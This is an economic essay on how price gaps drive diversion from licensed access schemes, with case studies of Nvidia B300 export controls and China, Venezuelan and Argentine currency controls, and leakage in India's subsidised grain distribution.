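# Do grey markets in cloud computing undermine licensed access to compute?

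## How a price gap gives licence holders a reason to resell

In October 2026, a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, among the most powerful processors for artificial intelligence (AI), sold for about $600,000 on the international market and a reported $2.8 million in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. (The article calls the machine a "rack", but the price fits the eight-chip server.) US export rules bar its sale to China. Anyone the rules allow to buy one could, in theory, resell it there for more than four times the price.

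Thubron recounts in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* that the United States has restricted exports of Nvidia's best AI chips to China since 2022 because it fears military use. Governments also subsidise computing time for start-ups, universities share out hours on their own machines, and cloud companies open accounts only for customers they have vetted. All of these are licensed access schemes, in which an authority decides who may obtain computing power, how much they may have and on what terms. The authority can be a company, such as Nvidia, which keeps its own whitelist of buyers.

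The official price is what an approved user pays through the authorised channel. The parallel market is all trade outside that channel. It is "grey" where the trade is lawful but unintended or its legality is unsettled, and "black" where the trade is plainly illegal. The premium is the percentage by which the parallel price exceeds the official price, which is 367% for the October server. Kiguel and O'Connell (1995), writing about foreign currency, held that the importance of a parallel market generally depends on the size of the premium. Diversion means that an approved holder passes the good to someone the authority meant to exclude, and leakage is the share of the controlled supply that is diverted.

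Remote access means using chips that stay in someone else's data centre, as every cloud customer does. Sellers usually measure it in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is the use of one AI chip (a graphics processing unit, or GPU) for one hour. An approved customer can divert GPU-hours by sharing a login, without shipping any hardware.

### Schemes that exclude and schemes that favour

Export licences exist to keep servers from particular people, so the authority worries little about how many a trusted buyer takes as long as none ends up with those people. Other schemes help particular people get something scarce by selling it to them for less than it would otherwise cost. *Can Rationing Increase Welfare?*, a study of the ration shops through which developing countries sell limited quantities of some goods at a fixed low price, explains why a government might want to do this. In its model, a government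 that cared only about efficiency would never open such a shop, but one that cared about welfare might, because the shops redistribute income and insure households against price swings.

The US government regards a Chinese laboratory's use of a B300 as harmful. By contrast, a ministry that subsidises computing time for students does not object to a bank using the same hours, but it does not want to pay for the bank's use.

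An export ban and a subsidy both let the approved user buy compute for less than others will pay. An export ban leaves the official price roughly where it was but raises what excluded buyers will pay, since they have no official seller to go to. A subsidy lowers the official price and leaves the outside price roughly where it was.

### When resale pays

Holding a licence in a market with a gap does not make resale profitable by itself. An approved user who thinks only about money will divert when:

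(parallel price − official price) − cost of moving the good > probability of being caught × loss if caught

The condition applies only if the good is fungible, meaning that one unit serves any buyer as well as another. Otherwise the approved user has nothing to sell at the going price on the parallel market.

For a server, the cost of moving includes freight, middlemen, false paperwork and the discount a buyer demands for a machine without a warranty. Nvidia told Reuters that it gives diverted systems no service or support, in a report that The Standard of Hong Kong carried in April 2026. The probability of getting caught depends partly on know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which require a seller to establish who its customer is and who owns or controls that customer. A reseller that is caught can lose the goods and face fines and possibly prison, but for an established firm the largest loss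 may be future access. Nvidia's whitelist more than halved the number of its authorised Asian buyers, Tom's Hardware reported, and a firm that drops off such a list loses the profit on every later machine it would have bought.

Suppose that moving the server costs $0.4 million and that a licence holder who gets caught loses $20 million. Both figures are invented, because smugglers do not publish their costs. The October gap of $2.2 million would leave $1.8 million after the cost of moving, which is 9% of the $20 million loss. The holder would therefore expect to profit from resale if they put the chance of getting caught below 9%.

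The same trade made no sense a year earlier. In late 2025 the server cost about $500,000 in the United States and about 4 million yuan in China, by The Standard's figures, and Thubron converts the yuan price to $589,000. That is a gap of under $0.1 million. Moving the machine would eat all of it and $0.3 million more, even with nobody watching. (Thubron also gives a lower US price, around $400,000. On that figure the gap roughly doubles and the trade still loses money.)

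People were selling B300 servers in China in late 2025, so either the invented $0.4 million must be too high for that period or the sellers were buying below the US price. The 9% figure illustrates the condition and is not an estimate.

In this example, much depends on the seller. A shell company set up for one deal has no future purchases to protect, so if its owners can avoid paying the fines, they risk only the $2.8 million sale. If the established firm diverts ten servers at once, its gain grows tenfold, but the largest part of its loss does not grow, because it can lose its licence only once.

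| Seller (invented costs and losses) | Gain after moving cost | Loss if caught | Break-even chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established firm, one server, October 2026 | $1.8m | $20m | 9% |
| Established firm, ten servers, October 2026 | $18m | about $45m | 40% |
| Shell company, one server, October 2026 | $1.8m | $2.8m | 64% |
| Any seller, one server, late 2025 | below −$0.3m | any | none: the trade always loses |

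Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are useful in practice because the threat of losing future access deters only a firm that plans to stay in business, and a supplier can't tell such a firm from a shell company without knowing who is behind the order.

### Two readings of a high premium

If resale left an easy profit at the going price, more licence holders would resell, and the price would fall until the two sides of the condition balanced. In a competitive parallel market, then, the premium should settle near the cost and risk of supplying it. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, derive the price for the drug trade:

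P = (c + A)(1 + θ) + θF

In this formula, c is what a unit would cost in a legal market, A is what the seller spends per unit to avoid detection, and F is the penalty per unit on top of confiscation. θ is the odds of getting caught (the probability of getting caught divided by the probability of getting away with it). The illegal price exceeds the legal cost by the avoidance spending, the expected value of confiscated goods and the expected punishment. The formula is the diversion condition at its break-even point. It gives the October price if c is $0.6 million, A is $0.4 million, the chance of getting caught is 9% and the penalty is $17.2 million on top of the lost $2.8 million sale.

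The risk component can be larger than all the others combined. In *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, Caulkins and Reuter (2010) attribute 24% of the cost of cocaine in 1990 to compensation for the risk of prison and 33% to the risk of violence. The wholesale price in Colombia was 1%. FedEx would carry a kilogram of something legal from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, while a kilogram of cocaine gained about $13,500 in value on the same trip.

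So a rising premium may be a sign that enforcement is having an effect, because suppliers face more risk and charge buyers for it. Where "the regulations are a joke", in the words of teaching slides from Kent State University, evasion costs little and the premium stays small.

But a premium can also rise because demand has grown. This can't happen in the model of Becker and colleagues, which assumes that suppliers can always deliver more at the same unit cost. That assumption fits banned servers badly, at least over a few months, because only a limited number leak and buyers bid against each other when demand rises. In The Standard's April report, four industry sources attributed the near-doubling of the Chinese price, to about 7 million yuan, both to strong demand from Chinese technology companies and to a smuggling crackdown that followed the US prosecution of a co-founder of the server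 maker Supermicro. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reported asking prices of up to $3.4 million in November, but that figure can't separate the effects of enforcement and demand either.

A higher price can result from stricter enforcement or greater demand, and the volume of smuggled machines can help tell them apart. Stricter enforcement reduces the number of machines that arrive, while greater demand increases it. When both happen together, the change in volume shows which effect is stronger, but smugglers hide how many machines they move.

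Even successful enforcement may reduce volume only a little. Becker and colleagues put the price elasticity of demand for drugs at about minus one half, so a 10% rise in price cuts consumption by roughly 5%. Buyers then spend more in total, and the crackdown draws extra resources into the trade. It is unclear whether Chinese demand for B300s is as insensitive to price. Domestic chips and rented foreign ones are at least partial substitutes, which should make it more sensitive.

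The American drug war suggests that neither a high price nor a low one is a reliable sign of how tough enforcement is. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that a cocaine seller's risk of imprisonment was more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985, yet the price fell by three quarters. Growing demand can't explain the fall, since it would have pushed the price up. They conclude that illegality plus modest enforcement keeps prices far above the legal level, and that tougher enforcement adds little once a market is established. IDPC's *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* (2014), a drug-policy network's summary of the research, also reports a lack of evidence that tougher enforcement raises prices, but notes that the studies are few and have serious problems. Enforcement is probably more effective for servers than it ever was for cocaine, because peasant farmers in many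 places can grow coca, whereas B300s come from one company that can stop selling to a buyer.

### Who gains when the official price is too low

When a price cap reduces supply, people who get the good officially pay less and everyone else pays more. In a textbook example from W. W. Norton's *When Do Price Ceilings Matter?*, bread would sell for $1.00 a loaf in an open market, but the law caps it at $0.50. Bakers bake less at that price, so customers who get a loaf can resell it for more than $1.00. Kenneth Boulding's 1947 note on black markets also dealt with a competitive market. *The Theory of the Black Market* (Plumptre, 1947), a reply to Boulding, cites the economist Bronfenbrenner for a similar result where firms have some market power. In that case too, the black-market price will usually be higher than the price with no control at all.

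Who gets it officially depends on how the authority shares it out. One way is a queue. *A Theory of Rationing by Waiting* (Barzel, 1974) is the classic treatment, and *Allocation of goods through non-price mechanisms* (Alderman, 1987) estimates a similar model, in which waiting time brings demand into line with supply much as a flexible price would. The true price is the money plus the value of the time. If a $10 good takes an hour's wait, its true price is $15 for someone who earns $5 an hour and $60 for someone who earns $50. Queues therefore favour people with lower hourly earnings. They also waste customers' time, because the seller gains nothing from the hours spent in line.

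Another way is to give everybody the same ration. Weitzman (1977), in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity*, asked when this is better than the market at getting a good to the people who need it. He defined need as what each person would buy if all incomes were equal, and measured failure as the average squared difference between that amount and what each person gets. Prices do better when needs vary a lot and incomes are fairly equal, while rations do better when needs are similar and incomes are unequal.

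Suppose two laboratories share ten chips and would buy eight and two if their budgets were equal. Equal rations give them five each, so each is off by three chips, and the loss, measured as the square of that error, is 9. Now suppose the needier laboratory is also the poorer one. If it can afford six chips on the open market, the loss is 4 and the market does better. If it can afford only four, the loss is 16 and rationing does better. Weitzman adds that, other things equal, a higher market price strengthens the case for rationing, because budgets then have more influence on who buys.

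Rationing gives some units to people who value them little, and *Price Controls and Consumer Surplus* shows that this misallocation can leave consumers as a group worse off even when the total supply is fixed. Letting people sell their rations moves the goods to whoever will pay most and compensates the sellers. Weitzman agrees but points out that the neediest may not end up with any more of the good.

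Sah (1987), in *Queues, Rations, and Market*, compares how the poor and the rich fare under different ways of allocating a good. The poor do best with rations they may resell, followed by rations they may not resell, queues, and an open market. The rich do best in the open market, provided they own more of the good than they would consume. Resale helps the poor because they can sell the part of their ration they would not have bought for themselves.

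Resale leaves some users worse off, however, because everyone claims their full ration once it can be resold for more than it costs. Suppose ten researchers share 100 subsidised GPU-hours, and five want 4 hours each while the other five want 16. Without resale, the light users take 20 hours and the heavy users get the remaining 80. If resale is possible, each researcher claims 10 hours, and a heavy user who still wants 16 must buy the other 6 at the parallel price. The light users have then turned part of a research subsidy into cash. Whether that is a failure depends on the authority's goal. Sah's ranking suggests that a resellable ration may be a decent way to help poor households, but a ministry that wanted more research done has less reason to be pleased.

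These gains from trade don't count in a scheme designed to exclude certain buyers, because the authority wants to prevent those buyers from benefiting. Becker and colleagues' argument about enforcement depends on this point. They argue that if demand is inelastic, enforcing a prohibition is worthwhile only if each unit consumed leaves society as a whole worse off, and that it isn't enough for the good to be worth less to society than to its buyer. Export controls on chips rest on the stronger claim, that excluded buyers' use of the chips makes society worse off overall.

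### When the official price is the higher one

The official price can also be higher than the price elsewhere. Buyers then leave the official channel if the saving exceeds the trouble and risk of buying elsewhere. The usual example is a tax. Smith (1976), in *The Legal and Illegal Markets for Taxed Goods*, applied the theory to state taxes on distilled spirits, and Becker and colleagues likewise allow for producers who go underground to escape a tax on a legal good. If a GPU-hour costs an approved user $3 through the scheme and $2 from an ordinary cloud company, the user can save $1 an hour by switching, with no risk and little trouble.

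Export licences can produce this case too. Thubron mentions a deal under which Nvidia and AMD give the US government a share of certain chip sales to China. That share works like a tax, and if it raised the licensed price above the smuggled one, even buyers with permission would have a reason to buy smuggled chips. Still, Becker and colleagues show that taxing a legal good, and punishing only those who evade the tax, could reduce consumption more than the best available enforcement of a ban.

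### What would count as undermining a scheme

Some diversion occurs in nearly every scheme of this kind, so its existence is a poor test of whether a scheme has failed. It is better to measure how much is diverted, what excluded users must pay, and whether intended users still get their share.

When a licensing scheme is meant to exclude certain users, the percentage of chips that leak can mislead, and leakage has to be compared with those users' demand as well as with total supply. If 5% of a million licensed chips leak, the authority has kept 95% of them where it wanted them, but the other 50,000 would fill six clusters of 8,000 chips. In 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, the Chinese AI developer Moonshot was discussing European capacity on the scale of one such cluster.

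The cost to excluded users measures how much a leaky scheme still achieves. At the October prices, a dollar bought a Chinese buyer about a fifth as much B300 hardware as it bought anyone else. That is a serious handicap, even for a buyer who can find as many servers as it can pay for. But the relevant price is that of the cheapest route. If the buyer can rent the same chips abroad at close to the ordinary rate, the price of a smuggled server is very weak evidence of how well the controls work.

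Whether intended users still get their share matters most in schemes that favour particular users. An exporter's trusted customer who diverts a server can often order another, so nobody else has to go without. A subsidised programme has a fixed number of GPU-hours, so each hour a student sells to a bank is one that another student can't have. Such a programme can also fail to reach its intended users without any leakage, if its official price is above the market price and students have gone elsewhere.

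## Official dollars and the street rate in Venezuela and Argentina

A dollar bought cheaply from a government agency is worth as much to its second owner as to its first, so currency is about as fungible as a good can be. It also costs little to move. In the diversion condition, the holder of an official allocation therefore mainly weighs the price gap against the chance of punishment.

A government creates the gap when it fixes the price of a dollar, in local money, below what people would pay. People then want more dollars than the central bank can supply, so officials choose who may buy. Everyone else pays the higher street price, known as the parallel rate. About a fifth of countries still have dual, multiple or parallel exchange rates. Kiguel and O'Connell, who drew on eight country studies for the World Bank, describe how the gap tends to grow. Loose budgets and money printing push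 up domestic prices while the official dollar stays at its old price, which makes it more of a bargain. Governments that do not want to raise the official price tighten the restrictions, and more people buy at the street rate.

These schemes usually stop savers from moving wealth abroad and give importers of food, medicine and machinery cheaper dollars than anyone else can get.

### Two ways to divert a cheap dollar

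One is over-invoicing, in which an importer claims to pay more for foreign goods than it does. In December 2013, Venezuela's official rate was 6.3 bolívars to the dollar and the street rate was about ten times that, according to Reuters (2013). Suppose an importer presented a $3 million invoice for a machine that cost $1 million. It would buy $3 million at the official rate for 18.9 million bolívars, spend $1 million on the machine, and sell the remaining $2 million on the street for about 126 million bolívars. It would end up with the machine and about 107 million bolívars more than it started with.

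An importer could make even more by buying no machine at all, which took only an invoice and a company to name on the application. But at that premium, a mostly honest importer that resold a tenth of its dollars got back what it had paid for all of them.

The other way is to resell a personal allocation. Venezuelans could buy a limited number of official dollars for travel, which they received as credit card spending power. Some withdrew the money as cash and sold it at home, a practice known as "scraping", according to Wikipedia's *National Center for Foreign Commerce*. At the December 2013 rates, $1,000 cost 6,300 bolívars and sold for about 63,000.

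### Venezuela's exchange agency

Venezuela set up its exchange agency, the Comisión de Administración de Divisas (CADIVI), in February 2003, after a political crisis in which capital fled the country. The state oil company had to sell its dollars to the central bank, and CADIVI decided who could buy them. According to a 2009 US embassy cable published by WikiLeaks, a dollar already sold for 5.3 bolívars on the street, against an official rate of 2.15. Travellers who bought dollars at the official rate could even make a profit on a trip, according to the cable, if they brought back goods to sell.

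| Date | Official rate (bolívars per dollar) | Street rate | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2.15 | 5.3 | 147% |
| December 2013 | 6.3 | about 63 | about 900% |
| December 2014 | 6.3 (food and medicine) | 173 | about 2,650% |

Venezuelans spent more than $4 billion on credit cards abroad from January to November 2007, up from just over $1 billion the year before, according to CADIVI figures reported by eTurboNews. International air travel rose by only a little over 40%. Some of the extra spending may have been real shopping, since cheap dollars make foreign goods cheap, but people who couldn't afford to use their allowances were selling them to people who could. Although the country was short of food, CADIVI approved less for food importers over the same period, $2.2 billion, than Venezuelans spent on cards abroad.

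The losses through companies were larger. Edmée Betancourt, then head of the central bank, and Jorge Giordani, then planning and finance minister, warned that shell companies had received $25–30 billion. The Caracas newspaper El Nacional (2014) noted that neither gave details. *Las 247 sancionadas* (2015) puts the diversion at more than $25 billion over three years. CADIVI sold about $92 billion at the official rate from 2010 to 2012, so if those were roughly the same three years, shell companies received between a quarter and a third of the dollars sold.

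The interior minister, Miguel Rodríguez Torres, told Reuters in December 2013 that shell firms must make up more than 40% of the businesses buying dollars. This is consistent with the other estimate, because the biggest allocations went to real firms such as carmakers, so the shell firms' share of the money could have been smaller than their share of the buyers.

These figures are all rough guesses by politicians. The government blamed the fraud on profiteers, which gave it a reason to exaggerate what private firms had taken, but the figures also embarrassed its own agency. Betancourt and Giordani's estimate leaves out real importers who padded their invoices and travellers who sold their allowances, so total leakage could well have been higher.

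### What the checks covered

CADIVI sold dollars only to identified buyers. Travellers had to apply to the agency and to their bank and show an air ticket, according to Havana Times. Some scrapers bought the ticket and stayed at home, so flights left the country with rows of empty seats. Companies faced procedures that El Nacional described as armoured on paper. Entrepreneurs responded by selling and renting out newly formed companies with the paperwork already in order. Others sold inside information about which types of import the agency was about to approve, or took a commission on each dollar it paid out. One company that imported parts for farm machinery was ten months old at the start of 2012 and won approval for $10.9 million that year.

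The trick was not new. Under the agency that ran Venezuela's exchange controls in the 1980s, a single businessman founded nineteen fake import companies.

Part of the failure was corruption, as officials took kickbacks. A stricter check on who owned a company and what it had traded before would have stopped some of the shell companies, much as it might stop those that buy chips for smugglers. But it would not have stopped an established importer with a padded invoice or a genuine traveller who sold her allowance, because both were who they claimed to be. To catch the importer, someone would have had to compare the invoice with the goods and know what the goods should cost.

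The government kept adding rules. In early 2008 it cut the allowance for internet purchases from $3,000 to $400 and introduced penalties for exchange offences. Caracas Chronicles' *Cadiva Chronicles* (2009) listed further rules for travellers, some of which may not yet have been in force. Travellers would apply separately for each trip and declare their dates and destinations, and their cards would work only on those dates. Anyone who used up a ten-day allowance in four days could expect an audit. By January 2014 the allowance also depended on the destination and the length of stay. Travellers to most Caribbean islands were allowed $500 for up to three days and $1,000 for eight days or more, within a yearly maximum of $3,000, according to Diario La Región (2014).

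In 2015 the government restricted the allowance to cards from state banks, and employees of those banks began selling the cards. PanAm Post (2015) reported that one from the Bank of Venezuela cost about $90 and took 15 days. Most of these rules required more information about the applicant or the trip. The threatened audit came closer to checking what people did with the money, as did a December 2013 demand that importers produce tax and sales documents for goods they had supposedly imported in the previous two years.

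By then few people had reason to fear punishment. Prosecutors were investigating 782 companies in August 2014 but had named only 166, and El Nacional reported that only two former CADIVI officials were known to have faced charges. President Nicolás Maduro also announced a commission of inquiry. Transparencia Venezuela's *What happened with the Cadivi case?* reports that the commission had not made clear whether it had identified any culprits.

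### Argentina's clamp

Argentina restricted purchases of dollars from 2011 to 2015 and again from 2019 to 2025. Argentines call the restrictions *el cepo*, "the clamp" (PBS, *Argentina secures IMF loan and ends most capital controls in key milestones*). In the first period, importers also needed permission for each purchase from abroad, and officials refused about 30% of requests without any published criteria. When a new government lifted those controls in December 2015, a dollar cost roughly 50% more on the street than at the official rate. The premium was larger in the second period, and in late 2023 the street price was more than double the official price.

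In the later years of the second clamp, individuals could buy no more than $200 a month, according to MIA's *Argentina to lift currency controls after securing new IMF loan* (2025). A cap that low makes diversion laborious, though it doesn't remove the reason to resell. Diverting $1 million in a month would have required 5,000 people to buy their full allowance, whereas a Venezuelan shell company could get that much with one approval.

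President Javier Milei's government lifted most currency limits on individuals on 14 April 2025 and let the peso move between 1,000 and 1,400 to the dollar. Just before the change, the street dollar cost roughly a quarter more than the official one. Within days the gap was under a tenth, because the official price rose and the street price fell. Few people will pay extra on the street for dollars they can buy at a bank, but some demand remained because people paying in cash could still buy only $100 a month officially, according to Argentina Reports' *Argentina’s decade-old monetary “clamp” ends following Milei’s newly signed IMF deal*. Most of the fall in the premium had come earlier, after Milei more than doubled the official price of the dollar in December 2023.

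### What a lasting premium does to official receipts

A premium diverts dollars the state has sold, and it also discourages people from selling dollars to the state. An exporter who must hand over its earnings at the official rate gains by smuggling goods out, or by under-invoicing them and keeping the difference abroad. Kiguel and O'Connell cite comparisons of trade records showing that under-invoiced exports and over-invoiced imports both increase when the premium rises.

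They also report Steven Kamin's study of forty large devaluations. Official exports fell before the devaluations, as the premium rose, and recovered surprisingly fast once devaluation brought the premium down. Changes in the premium affected official exports more than changes in the inflation-adjusted official rate did, which suggests that many of the missing exports had moved to unofficial channels. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because a shortage of official dollars can itself lead people to expect a devaluation and push up the premium.

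Over longer periods the losses can be severe. Ghana's recorded exports fell from 23.9% of GDP in 1970 to 11.6% in 1985, and Tanzania's from 28.4% to 15.6%. Part of the drop came from lower production, but in the early 1980s smugglers took most of Ghana's cocoa crop to neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire.

Venezuela was less exposed to this because the state itself earned most of the country's dollars, from oil, but it lost money by selling them too cheaply. Kiguel and O'Connell estimate that the loss averaged 20.5% of GDP over four years of its 1980s scheme, compared with selling at the street rate. The loss falls to 4.7% if the dollar's true value was only 60% of the street rate, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Argentina's central bank gained about 2.1% of GDP over seven years because it bought more dollars from private firms than it sold to them. Exporters bore that cost, and under-invoicing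 reduced the government's revenue from export taxes.

### Controls that leak and still do something

Defenders of exchange controls can still argue that a control may help for a while even if people evade it. In a crisis the street rate often overshoots, and a separate official rate can keep the panic from raising the price of every import at once. Kiguel and O'Connell find that this works best for the first six to nine months. After that, traders find ways to move money between the two markets, and prices increasingly follow the street rate. Venezuela's 1983 scheme followed this pattern. Inflation rose little at first, but it went from 10% in 1982 to about 30% in 1988. The government had planned to end the scheme after three years but kept it for six, and people with access to cheap dollars had good reason to lobby for keeping it.

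Controls have lasted longer without serious damage where the premium stayed small. Belgium ran a dual system from 1957 to 1990 with an average premium of about 2%, and Colombia tolerated a parallel market with a premium averaging about 6%. Kiguel and O'Connell credit sound budgets and monetary policy, but say it is hard to tell whether either country did better than it would have with a single rate. The evidence that dual systems protect reserves is also mixed. Capital flight from Mexico increased after it introduced a dual system in 1982, partly because the government spent dollars to hold down the street rate.

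A leaky subsidy can also reach some of the people it was meant for. In Venezuela after 2003, the prices of controlled foods followed the street dollar much less closely than other food prices did. This helped shoppers who could find those foods, though many could not because of shortages.

Argentina's exit from currency controls in 2025 is the best recent case for delaying their removal. Milei kept the controls until the gap between the official and street rates had narrowed and a loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had topped up the central bank's reserves, according to Value the Markets' *Argentina says it will lift the country's strict currency controls*. Without that money, companies rushing to send trapped profits home might have caused a run on the peso. LatinNews' *End of currency controls largely successful, for now* (2025) reported that the peso was holding up a month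 later. Nobody can know whether an earlier exit would have failed, and keeping the controls longer also discouraged the foreign investment Milei wanted.

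## Subsidised grain in India's ration shops

In Venezuela, most of the people who resold cheap dollars had applied for them themselves. India's subsidised grain passes through several more hands on its way to the buyer, and most of the grain that goes missing does so before it reaches the entitled household.

India's Public Distribution System (PDS) gave free rice and wheat to 789 million people in October 2025, according to IMPRI, an Indian policy institute. The budget for 2026–27 is 2.27 trillion rupees, and PRS's *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis* puts the food subsidy at 0.6% of GDP.

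### From the farm to the ration card

The central government buys grain from farmers at prices it announces in advance. Its main purchasing agency, the Food Corporation of India, keeps the grain in a central pool, and the government allocates a quantity to each state, according to ISAS's *India's Food Security Bill* (2018). The state collects its share from the corporation's depots and moves it to "fair price shops", whose dealers need a licence from the state. The state also decides which households get a ration card. The National Food Security Act of 2013 limits coverage to 75% of people in rural areas and 50% in towns, according to PRS's *Demand for Grants 2024-25 Analysis*. Most cardholders are entitled to 5 kg per person per month. The poorest, called Antyodaya households, get 35 kg a month whatever their size.

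The issue price is what the cardholder pays. In Bihar, one of India's poorest states, rice cost 3 rupees a kilogram at the ration shop around 2014. Drèze (2023), in *Food for Nought*, called this a token payment, and the government waived it from January 2023.

The grain is worth far more outside the shop. Das, Roy and Gulati, in *Rationalising Public Distribution System in India*, a study for the Delhi think tank ICRIER, value about 20 million tonnes of missing grain at 691 billion rupees. That works out at roughly 35 rupees a kilogram. It is probably closer to what the grain costs the government than to what a trader would pay a dishonest dealer, but even half of it would leave the dealer a large profit. (A percentage premium means nothing when the official price is zero, so the gap in rupees is the better measure here.)

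### Who is in a position to sell it

A transporter can sell a sack before it reaches the shop. A dealer can tell customers that the month's grain has not arrived, or hand over 4 kg and write down 5. He can also record sales to people who never came or do not exist. These are all supplier-side diversion, in which someone who handles the good for the entitled users sells it elsewhere. The diversion condition applies to the dealer as it does to an importer with cheap dollars, even though the dealer was never meant to have the grain for himself.

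Most households have little to resell. The government estimates that the 806 million people the Act covered eat more than 85.56 million tonnes of cereals a year (Mukherjee, *No basis for claims of large-scale public distribution system leak*). That is nearly 9 kg per person per month, so a 5 kg ration covers little more than half of what people eat, and they have to buy the rest. An Antyodaya household of two or three people is an exception, because its 35 kg ration is probably more than it needs.

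The best evidence that suppliers were responsible comes from two groups of cardholders who used the same shops. Before the 2013 Act took effect, states gave separate cards to families below and above the official poverty line. *Understanding Leakages in the Public Distribution System* (Drèze and Khera, 2015) compares the grain the government released for each group in 2011–12 with the amount households said they had bought.

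| Quota, 2011–12 | Grain released | Households reported buying | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the poverty line | 34.2m tonnes | 23.9m tonnes | 30% |
| Above the poverty line | 17.2m tonnes | 5.6m tonnes | 67% |

The quota for better-off families accounted for a third of the grain but more than half of what went missing. The government had used this quota to clear surplus stocks, so the amount changed from year to year. Families often didn't know what they were due, and dealers made sure they didn't find out. In some states most of the quota went to the black market, and families treated their ration card as a card for buying kerosene. Poor families had a fixed entitlement that they were more likely to know about, and a 2011 field survey in nine states found that they received about 84% of it.

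So a dealer's chance of being caught depended partly on whether his customers could tell that grain was missing. The split between the two quotas is not exact, because some states had other types of card and interviewers had to decide how to classify them. But a second survey showed the same pattern, with 21% missing from the poorer families' quota and 56% from the other.

### How much goes missing

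Nearly all the national estimates calculate leakage by subtracting the ration grain that households report receiving in a national survey from the grain that states collected from the Food Corporation. The result includes spoilage, transport losses and late deliveries as well as theft. It leaves out resale by households, because a family that sells its ration still reports having received it. The estimates therefore can't show how common household resale is. The argument that resale matters less than leakage rests on the size of the ration and the large amounts of grain that disappear before reaching households.

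| Period | Estimated leakage | Made by | Household survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | 54% | Drèze and Khera | National Sample Survey |
| 2004–05 | 49% | Drèze and Khera | India Human Development Survey |
| 2011–12 | 42% | Drèze and Khera | National Sample Survey |
| 2011–12 | 32% | Drèze and Khera | India Human Development Survey |
| 2011–12 | 47% | Gulati and Saini | National Sample Survey |
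| 2022–23 | 28% | Das and colleagues | Household Consumption Expenditure Survey |
| 2022–23 | 22% | article in The Hindu | Household Consumption Expenditure Survey |

The choice of survey alone changed the 2011–12 leakage estimate by ten percentage points. Drèze and Khera suspect that the lower estimate is closer to the truth, because the Human Development Survey concentrates on public services and households seem more likely to forget ration purchases than to invent them. The method can also underestimate leakage. For Jammu and Kashmir, it gives leakage of minus 3.7% in 2011–12, which would mean that people bought more ration grain than the state received.

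The small difference between 42% and 47% decided whether the system seemed to be improving. Ashok Gulati and Shweta Saini, whose working paper fed into a government committee's 2015 report, saw no decline because they compared their figure with other people's older estimates instead of applying their own method to earlier years, as The Hindu explained. Drèze and Khera replied that Gulati and Saini had counted too much grain going in, including about 5 million tonnes of special allocations that were either already in the total or belonged to an earlier period. Adding 5 million tonnes to Drèze and Khera's own figure for grain released raises their estimate from 42% to 47%.

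The government rejects the leakage estimate for 2022–23. In *Addressing the PDS Leakage* (2025), a written answer in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, the food ministry objects that grain collected from depots is not the same as grain distributed, because some is in transit, some is in reserve and some goes to other welfare schemes. Das and colleagues had already left out grain for welfare institutions, hostels and the armed forces, according to a passage of their study quoted in The Wire's *Union Food Ministry Challenges ICRIER Report on Significant Leakages Under PDS*. Stocks in transit affect a full-year estimate only if they were larger at the end of the year than at the start. The ministry also pointed to the 85.56 million tonnes of cereals that cardholders eat, which exceeds the 71 million tonnes the scheme distributed. But the larger figure includes grain people bought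 in ordinary shops, so it doesn't show that their rations arrived.

The survey itself is a better reason for doubt. Anand (2024), in *What does the Data from the Household Consumer Expenditure Survey 2022-23 tell us?*, argues that its design tends to exclude poor households and that its results are not comparable with earlier rounds. If it missed people who rely heavily on rations, it would understate what households received and make leakage look too high. The estimate also varies between calculations. The 22% comes from an article in The Hindu, which the exam-coaching company Vajiram & Ravi summarises. The summary also gives 18.2% for a calculation in which the periods match exactly, but does not explain the difference.

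Still, both camps' estimates now imply a fall between 2011–12 and 2022–23, of 19 percentage points in Gulati's two papers and 20 in the other pair.

By Drèze and Khera's figures, the amount of grain that went missing rose from 16 million tonnes in 2004–05 to 21 million in 2011–12, because the scheme grew faster than the leakage rate fell. Das and colleagues' figure for 2022–23 is again about 20 million. The share reaching households rose a great deal, but the black market may have had about as much ration grain to sell as before.

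### What Chhattisgarh and Bihar changed

Drèze and Khera estimate that Chhattisgarh, in central India, cut its leakage from 52% in 2004–05 to 9% in 2011–12. The state lowered the issue price, computerised its records, and transferred the shops from private dealers to village councils and self-help groups. It also introduced "doorstep delivery", in which a separate agency brings the grain to the shop, so the seller no longer controls it in transit. Finally, it extended rations to nearly everyone, which made it easier for people to know what they were entitled to and gave more of them a reason to complain when they didn't get it.

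Odisha copied much of this, and its leakage fell from 76% to 25%. In Koraput, one of its poorest districts, 97% of 793 sampled households had received their full entitlement for three months.

Bihar had been losing 80% to 90% of its subsidised grain. It introduced tracking coupons in about 2011, with mixed results, and then drew up a new list of cardholders from census data. About three quarters of rural households got a card, and for the first time most people knew they were due 5 kg each. Opposition parties helped them demand it ahead of a state election. In a survey of 1,000 rural households, those with cards had received close to 80% of their entitlement in the previous month. Some dealers still charged 4 rupees instead of 3, or gave 4 kg instead of 5.

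Drèze and Khera take the sharp declines in these states as confirmation that the reforms worked. In their table, leakage was flat in Uttar Pradesh and Madhya Pradesh, which had not reformed, but it fell from 89% to 51% in Assam and from 85% to 44% in Jharkhand, neither of which they count among the bold reformers. The reforming states also changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of their decline came from doorstep delivery and how much from wider coverage.

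In Bihar, sources disagree even about when leakage fell. Drèze and Khera put it at 24% in 2011–12, though they note that field surveys from that time still found one of the most corrupt systems in the country. The Wire's *Gujarat Among Top Three States With Maximum PDS Leakage* gives ICRIER's figures of 69% for that year and 19% for 2022–23. By ICRIER's figures, most of the improvement came after 2011–12, and Das and colleagues credit the electronic sales machines that the government began installing in shops in about 2016. But the survey of 1,000 households had already found a much better system before those machines arrived.

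### Fingerprints in Jharkhand

The machines check the customer's identity against Aadhaar, India's national identity number, which is linked to a person's fingerprints. By March 2025, shops were making this check for about 98% of the grain they distributed, according to the ministry. In its answer to parliament, the ministry credited the checks with reducing leakage to ineligible people.

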